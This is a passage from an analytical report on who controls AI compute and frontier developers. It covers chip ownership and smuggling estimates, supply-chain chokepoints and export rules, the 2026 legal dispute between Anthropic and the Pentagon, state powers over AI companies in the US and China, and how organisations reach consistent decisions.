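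The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. One adds up the chips allegedly diverted from legal supply chains and scales up the total, assuming that investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's sales already include these chips, so counting them as China's leaves the world total unchanged. It raises China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9% on the central estimate, and to about 13% at the top of the range.

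Epoch also attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It counts chips from about the time of sale, although they can take months to start running. If the delay is three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million units were running at the end of 2025.

A chip owner can choose its customers, set the price, and decide whether to renew a contract, but it usually has little say over what a customer builds while the contract runs. For example, Anthropic uses many chips owned by Amazon but chooses Claude's guardrails itself.

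### Who uses them

Epoch estimates chip use from electricity and spending. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of each generation of Nvidia chips and a guess at the mix of generations. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers, so the estimates for their AI divisions are much less certain.

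The table compares chip ownership with chip use at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures for use and their 90% intervals come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Chinese total comes from applying the percentages above to 20 million units.

| Company or group | Owns | Uses for its own AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.6 (1.0–2.5), at Google DeepMind |
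| Meta | about 2.3 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6), at Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |
| SpaceXAI | most of what it uses | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |
| All companies based in China | about 1.1, or 1.8 with smuggled chips | no estimate |

Google owns more than twice as much compute as Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. OpenAI may have used slightly more than Google DeepMind, though their intervals overlap too much to be sure. The lack of a figure for Chinese developers is a serious gap. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only American developers, and the ownership data exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

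The five American developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. A developer can't devote its whole share to building new models, because it also has to serve its customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

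The right to use chips can change hands much faster than their ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor SpaceX, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal gives Anthropic more compute while the contract lasts, but it also gives SpaceX some influence over what happens afterwards.

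These shares are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers together had sold by the end of 2025. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and doubles in about two and a half years. Epoch doesn't expect such growth to continue indefinitely, because the two companies would run out of other people's compute to absorb.

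### Which country they are in

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is close to the share of compute that China owns when smuggled chips are included. This is mildly reassuring about the estimate's accuracy, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

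A different pair of figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, is more widely quoted. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* dates them to May 2025 and describes them as shares of the performance of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips working together. They come from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses the same shares to say that the United States "controls" 75% of frontier compute, which is too strong because companies own most of those chips.

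Customs records can also reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A host government can inspect a data centre, tax it, cut off its electricity or, in an emergency, seize it. But the government may not know what the chips are computing, because customers can use them from anywhere. Chinese companies have rented American chips in third countries this way, and on 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule to stop them took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting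 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI uses over two thousand times that much. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that linked sites count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

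The United States can threaten the future chip supply of a data centre's owner in Malaysia, even though it has no police there. Nvidia, a private company, can make the same threat. That month it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, which questions how well the limit has worked.

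### Who can stop the supply

Several steps in making an AI chip are chokepoints, where so few suppliers can do the work that they can cut others off. Often more governments can give these suppliers orders than there are suppliers, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with authority | China's position |
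|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands, United States | No advanced machines of its own likely before 2030 |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | SMIC packs transistors about half as densely |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea, United States | CXMT is about two generations behind |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei will produce under 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
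| Power | Local utilities, on-site generators | Host country | Less short of power than the United States |

**Lithography** machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also produce advanced chips, but they must expose each wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. The Netherlands and Japan are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines in general, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

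**Fabrication** of the leading designs depends heavily on the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but Haver Analytics expects the shift in production to take several years. Epoch estimates that China, which also relies on imported chips, is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore hurt both countries, which makes it a poor way to gain a lead. The United States exercises authority over fabrication through export rules. Foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, must presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers are subject to export controls, and the November rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

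**High-bandwidth memory** stores data beside the processor and supplies it fast enough to keep the processor busy. It made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Its supply is currently Huawei's biggest constraint. Huawei has been using up stockpiled Samsung memory, and it designed one version of its newest chip around slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. By then, the weakness of its processors would be the larger problem.

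**Chip design** is less of a chokepoint for Google, which designs its own chips with help from Broadcom, than for a Chinese developer choosing between Huawei's chips and those Nvidia may legally sell in China. The US government can also let more chips through, and one licensing decision could matter more than several years of Chinese industrial policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

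**Electric power** has no single dominant supplier comparable to ASML. A data centre needs a connection to the local grid or its own generators, and SpaceX's site in Memphis has used both. Utilities and regulators can delay a project for years, but the developer can often build elsewhere. Power matters more as a limit on how much a whole country can build, and *US vs China* argues that it constrains American expansion in ways it doesn't constrain China's.

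### Blocking without being able to build

Making a chip requires every step in the supply chain, so an actor can stop production by controlling a single step that nobody else can replace. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, and the whole European Union has less than 5% of the compute in MUFG's chart. Yet in 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Seven years later, the lack of EUV machines still limits how densely SMIC can pack transistors.

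Export restrictions did not stop China from making AI chips. Huawei's AI chips are made with DUV machines. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American export restrictions, after which the Commerce Department could apply American law to their machines directly. It would also end the servicing of machines already in China. The loss of servicing may be the stronger threat, because China can stockpile new machines but not maintenance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers have enough machines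 for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance, factories would start losing output within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them.

The Dutch government opposes the bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that if the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

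The dispute favors whoever wants to block a sale, because one government's refusal is enough to prevent it, as with the EU's foreign policy decisions. If three governments must each approve a sale, and each is independently 80% likely to do so, the chance that all three approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Each additional government with authority over the sale makes it harder to complete. The Netherlands can stop ASML from selling to China without Washington's agreement, but it can't guarantee that ASML will be allowed to sell.

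Blocking is also expensive for the country that does it. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 from China, and its finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. Blocking also gives the target a reason to develop a substitute, so a chokepoint is probably most useful to a government that rarely uses it.

Segal lists the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope for an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain. They are far behind in models. In 2024, Europe produced three notable models, China fifteen and the United States forty. South Korea's memory makers and the Netherlands' lithography company give their governments more bargaining power than a few extra percent of the world's compute would. Malaysia is in a weaker position because it mainly hosts chips owned by others, who can expand in another country,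 and because the November rule now requires licences for most shipments there. Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly and still need enormous amounts of compute.

### Who has capable models

China's developers are much closer to the Americans in model quality than in compute. *US vs China* reports that Stanford's AI Index 2026 puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percentage points apart, and gives a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 points for early 2023. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed, because the recent figure appears to come from Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, while the older figures match gaps on exam-style tests. Users may also see little difference in everyday answers between models that differ a lot on long technical tasks.

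In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Such estimates can only include models that outsiders can test. If an American developer withholds its best system for several months, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected partners, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

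Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, also lag behind the best closed models. Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it still described models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". The lag affects how long a closed developer keeps control. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, a government that bans the closed model delays access to that level of capability by about six months. The June order against Mythos and Fable worked because Anthropic could switch both models off, but not even the developer can switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

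People who use open-weight models still depend on the chip supply chain. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose documentation mentioned training on Huawei chips, though others may do so without disclosing it. Serving a downloaded model to millions of people also takes a lot of chips.

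China's shortage of compute may matter most in serving customers. A developer can train a competitive model on a modest share of the world's chips, especially if it can learn from others' published methods, but each additional customer requires more computing power. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and free downloads may explain part of that gap, so it is unclear from revenue alone how much is due to a lack of chips.

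## What disputes between governments and companies show about their relative power

Budgets, soldiers and chips are useful for comparing actors only if they help predict who gets their way. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, even though the US government exceeds Anthropic many times over on nearly every measure discussed so far. Someone going by those measures alone would have expected Anthropic to give in.

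### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. That July, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had it.

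In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The department argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it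 out. Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The department formally applied the label on 3 March under two separate laws. Anthropic is the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. But on 4 March the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." This suggests that the department used the label more to gain leverage in the negotiations than because it feared sabotage.

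Anthropic sued twice because Congress assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider ban and the label under the first law. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the label under the second. The United States was by then at war with Iran. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

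In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in military systems, and argued mainly that it could not trust the company. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

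On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The label under the second law was still in force because Judge Lin had no power over it, so the statement did not defy the court ruling. The D.C. Circuit upheld that label on 25 September by two to one.

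The courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive. It held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, doesn't require one, and that a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

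On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't include the rehearing requests that the court turned down. A government appeal in the California case was still open in October.

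### Who got what

Dahl's point that power has a limited scope is useful here, because the government had different success with each of its aims.

| Issue | What the government wanted | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The two limits on Claude's use | Anthropic's agreement to drop them | Anthropic still refuses |
| Military systems and defence contracts | No use of Claude | Achieved |
| Other federal agencies | No use of Claude | Blocked by Judge Lin |
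| Contractors' unrelated business | No dealings with Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |

In Dahl's terms, the threats gave the government about zero power over the two limits, since Anthropic would have kept them with or without the threats. One reason is that the government was a fairly small customer. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A ban on dealing with any military contractor would have been far more dangerous, because those contractors include some of the companies that own the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose billions of dollars.

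Judge Lin suspended that ban within a month, so in this case a court protected the company where it was most vulnerable. But a judge can act only after the damage has begun. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order, and the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies soon did the same.

The government could also choose between laws. In the words of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it "only had to win once" to create legal risks for contractors, while Anthropic had to win both cases to remove the label. If Anthropic had a 70% chance in each court and the cases were independent, its chance of winning both was 49%. An assessment of how far courts limit an executive should therefore count the alternative legal routes to the same result, as well as the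 government's record in court.

The phase-out also tested how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military kept using Claude to sort intelligence. Replacing Claude was difficult partly because it was embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising such data, which the company Palantir operates. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon did not announce until October, weeks after its own deadline, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report).

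Replacing one supplier therefore took a very rich customer more than seven months. The delay gave Anthropic some protection but little bargaining power, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to take over the work. A supplier with no close competitor could have demanded much better terms. Anthropic came closer to that position with its cybersecurity model, Mythos. Several agencies discussed using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it.

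Michael's later remarks suggest that the exclusion may not be complete. On 20 November he told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or the other uses Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news item. This claim is narrower than October's statement that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

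The label may have mattered more to other developers than to Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep its safety commitments if it risks the same treatment for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Congress could remove that risk. A defence bill before it in July included a ban on labelling domestic companies for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing.

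### How the US government could direct or take over a developer

The Pentagon chose to use one of its milder powers. The others could in principle give the government more control, but each has legal limits, and some would be hard to use effectively.

| Power | What the government could do | Main legal limit | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Refuse to buy, or exclude a supplier from contracts | No retaliation for speech; each law covers only certain contracts | Loss of the product; the developer may not need the money |
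| Defense Production Act | Put its orders ahead of other customers' | Doubtful whether it can force a company to change its product or terms | Needs the developer's cooperation |
| Emergency economic powers | Freeze assets and forbid transactions | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest | Better at stopping work than directing it |
| Nationalisation | Own the company and appoint its managers | Needs authority from Congress, and compensation | Staff can leave; much of the compute belongs to others |

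The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress wrote the law with goods such as steel in mind, and it is unclear whether the law covers a dispute about terms of use. The Commerce Department's rules normally allow a supplier to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

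In a dispute under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could argue that it has never supplied Claude without the two limits. The government could reply that the limits are only words in a contract and that it wants the same model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the limits. That finding helped the company in her court because it undermined the claim of sabotage, but it might help the government in a case under the Act. An order to train a new model with different behaviour would be harder to defend, since the company would have to design something it doesn't sell. Judge Lin also noted that Hegseth's ultimatum was contradictory, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a threat.

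**Emergency economic powers** come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. An AI company's foreign investors or customers might provide that interest. The Supreme Court limited the law's use in February 2026, ruling that it does not authorise tariffs. The June order against Mythos and Fable relied on export controls, a separate power better suited to keeping a model from foreigners.

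A well-known precedent for **nationalisation** is President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not given him that power. An older law allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but its wording fits a factory much better than an AI laboratory.

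Congress could pass a new law to take over Anthropic, but the government would then have to pay the owners. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion in November 2026, so a full purchase could cost most of a year's federal discretionary spending. A partial stake is much cheaper. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. But even full ownership would bring the government few chips, because Anthropic rents nearly all its compute. The government also could not stop researchers from resigning.

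The US government's powers over AI companies are strongest when it wants to stop something. An export order can shut down a model within hours. Both of the government's successes against Anthropic in 2026 were of this kind. It suspended Mythos and Fable in June, and it excluded Claude from defence work. No American official has yet forced a frontier developer to build something against its will.

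### How China's party-state controls companies

China's best-known dispute with a technology company ended much faster. Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, planned to raise at least $34 billion in November 2020 in what would have been the world's largest stock-market listing. It wanted to keep expanding its lending with little capital of its own, while regulators wanted to treat it more like a bank. On 24 October Ma publicly criticised the regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange halted the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

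Ant accepted a restructuring and did not sue. Ma gave up control in 2023, and regulators fined the group about $1 billion that July. Investors had been ready to value Ant at over $300 billion, but this did not protect it. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic listed its shares while its dispute with the government was still in the courts.

The Chinese Communist Party also has ways to influence a company before any dispute begins. Its constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, these organisations discuss major decisions before the board does, while in many private ones they mostly organise training and social events. Because their role varies so much, the number of organisations would be a poor measure of the Party's control.

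Special management shares, often called golden shares, give governments more direct influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. This gives the state more influence than a 1% stake suggests. The other two directors can outvote the investor's appointee, but the appointee learns of plans early and represents a shareholder whose allies can withdraw the company's licences.

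Travel limits are probably the tool best suited to AI, because AI development depends so much on a few people. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some staff at the developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Such limits let a government keep knowledge in the country without owning the company.

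A government can keep power over a company that has moved its headquarters abroad, as China did with Manus, which makes AI agents. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

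Beijing has been less successful when it wanted a company to achieve something difficult. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The state could change which chips the company used, but the model came out late. Party control doesn't remove the shortage of good chips, so China's easy victories over its companies don't show that it can get any AI system it orders.

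### AI companies' spending on elections

American companies can also try to change who holds government power. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

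The groups had mixed results in the March primaries. In North Carolina, an affiliate of Public First Action spent more than $1 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat her challenger. In Illinois, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

A count of winners is weak evidence of power, since donors can raise their success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Under Dahl's formula, a donor's power would be the difference between a candidate's chances of winning with the money and without it. Foushee's close race is therefore better evidence of power than an easy victory would be, although many other things could also have decided it. Donors can also influence politicians they never advertise against, if those politicians soften a bill to avoid becoming a target.

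The sums are large for a single issue but small compared with the $16 billion that campaigns for federal office spent in 2024. Some of the companies' spending cancels out because they support opposing policies, so the total is a poor measure of the AI industry's political power.

### A company with its own army

Today's AI companies have almost no armed force of their own, so their disputes with governments can't show whether a company with an army could resist a state. The obvious historical case is the English East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter and gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. By the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's own, with more than 200,000 soldiers, mostly Indians under British officers.

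Parliament still took control of the Company, though slowly. In 1773 the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament passed its first major law to regulate it. A government board began supervising the Company's rule in India in 1784. The Company lost its monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and the right to trade at all in 1833. After many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The Company opposed the transfer with a petition drafted by one of its officials, the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

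The East India Company had real military power in India, but it could not realistically have used its army against Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived and held property in Britain, it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years, and its officers were British subjects who would probably have refused to fight the Crown. When thousands of its European soldiers protested in 1859, they complained that they had not been offered a bounty for transferring to the Crown's service.

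That is a reason to doubt that an AI company could defy its home government just by acquiring weapons. But the East India Company kept ruling large parts of India for 85 years after Parliament began to restrain it, and Indians had no vote in either Parliament or the Company. Even a state that is certain to prevail over a company can take too long to help many of the people the company governs.

### The disputes that never become visible

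All these cases are unusual because somebody resisted, or at least did something the government felt it had to stop. A company that expects to lose may give way before there is anything to report. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a similar problem in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Parties tend to settle cases with an obvious winner, so those that reach trial are disproportionately close. Under certain assumptions, each side wins about half of these trials, even if the law strongly favours one of them.

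Suppose a government wants 100 things from companies. The companies quietly accept 80, fight over 20 and lose 10 of those fights. An observer sees the government win half the disputes, though it got its way in 90 cases out of 100. Suppose instead that officials quietly abandon 80 demands because they expect to lose, and win 10 of the remaining 20. The observer sees the same record, but the government got its way only 10 times.

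AI companies that don't dispute a government's demands may agree with them or may have decided that a fight isn't worth it, and there are probably cases of both. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and either reason could explain why. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, both without any public ultimatum. A company that signs a voluntary accord may also be giving up something it would otherwise have had to defend.

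An assessor can partly correct for this by looking at what companies changed before anyone threatened them and comparing the terms that different suppliers accept from the same customer. Court records also help. The public knows about Michael's friendly email of 4 March because Anthropic sued. Chinese companies almost never sue the central government over such matters, so there is much less evidence of what they refused, what they bargained for and what officials decided not to ask for. Beijing's power over its AI companies is probably greater than Washington's, but the visible disputes can't show by how much.

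## How well an organisation can act as one

To act as one, an organisation has to settle on a position, get its members to carry it out, and be able to change it when it turns out to be wrong. When an organisation sends mixed signals, outsiders often can't tell whether it is divided or using them as a tactic, although a divided organisation will behave differently later on from a united one. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon's technology chief sent Anthropic a friendly email a day after his department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The email may have been a bargaining tactic, or it may mean that officials in the department wanted different things.

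### Majority votes that contradict one another

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that a group that adopts the majority view on each question can end up with inconsistent positions, even when every member's own views are consistent.

Suppose three directors of an AI company are deciding whether to release a model. They all agree that the company should release it if it is both safe and well protected against theft, and otherwise should not.

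| | Is it safe? | Is it well protected? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board's decisions contradict each other, even though each director's views are consistent. The board has decided by majority vote that the model is safe and well protected, that the company should release any model that is both, and that it should not release this one. A regulator who asks about safety and a customer who asks about the release date will get inconsistent answers.

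If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on safety and protection, a board of three will contradict itself in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9% of the time. For a very large group the figure approaches 25%. The real rate could be quite different because colleagues usually influence each other, but a board that votes on many connected questions will probably contradict itself eventually.

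List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid such inconsistency while meeting three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. So a group must give up one of these conditions. The directors could vote only on safety and protection and deduce from those votes whether to release the model, but then the company releases it although two of the three oppose doing so. They could vote only on the release, but then the model stays unreleased and the engineers don't know what to fix. Or they could let the chief executive decide everything, which produces consistent decisions if the chief executive is consistent.

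In this example the choice of procedure decides the outcome, so whoever chooses it has power that a count of votes wouldn't show. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit also discuss a slower method, in which members take a provisional vote, look for contradictions with their earlier decisions, and then reconsider. This method depends on somebody keeping track of those decisions and on members being willing to give way.

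### Instructions that fade on the way down

A consistent decision still has to reach the people who carry it out. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that managers lose some control at every level of a hierarchy, and that this limits how large a company can usefully grow. If a fraction a of an instruction survives each layer, the share that reaches the bottom of n layers is

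share that survives = aⁿ

If each layer of management preserves 90% of an instruction (a = 0.9), about 73% of it survives three layers and 48% survives seven. More than half can therefore be lost over seven layers even if no single manager is very disobedient.

An organisation can remove layers by giving each manager more people to supervise. Suppose a company has about 10,000 people at the bottom, and a, the share of an instruction that survives each layer, is 0.9. If each manager supervises 10 people, an instruction passes through four layers and 66% of it survives. If each supervises 22, it passes through three layers and 73% survives. But a manager with 22 subordinates has less time for each of them, which may lower a. If a falls to 0.8, only 51% survives. Flattening this company helps only if a stays above roughly 0.87.

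The model leaves out most of what managers do to limit these losses, such as checking up on people, repeating themselves, and talking directly to staff several levels down. If they catch and correct half the losses at each layer, the share that survives each layer (a) rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and 70% of an instruction survives seven layers. Shared beliefs help too, because people who want the same result need less detailed orders.

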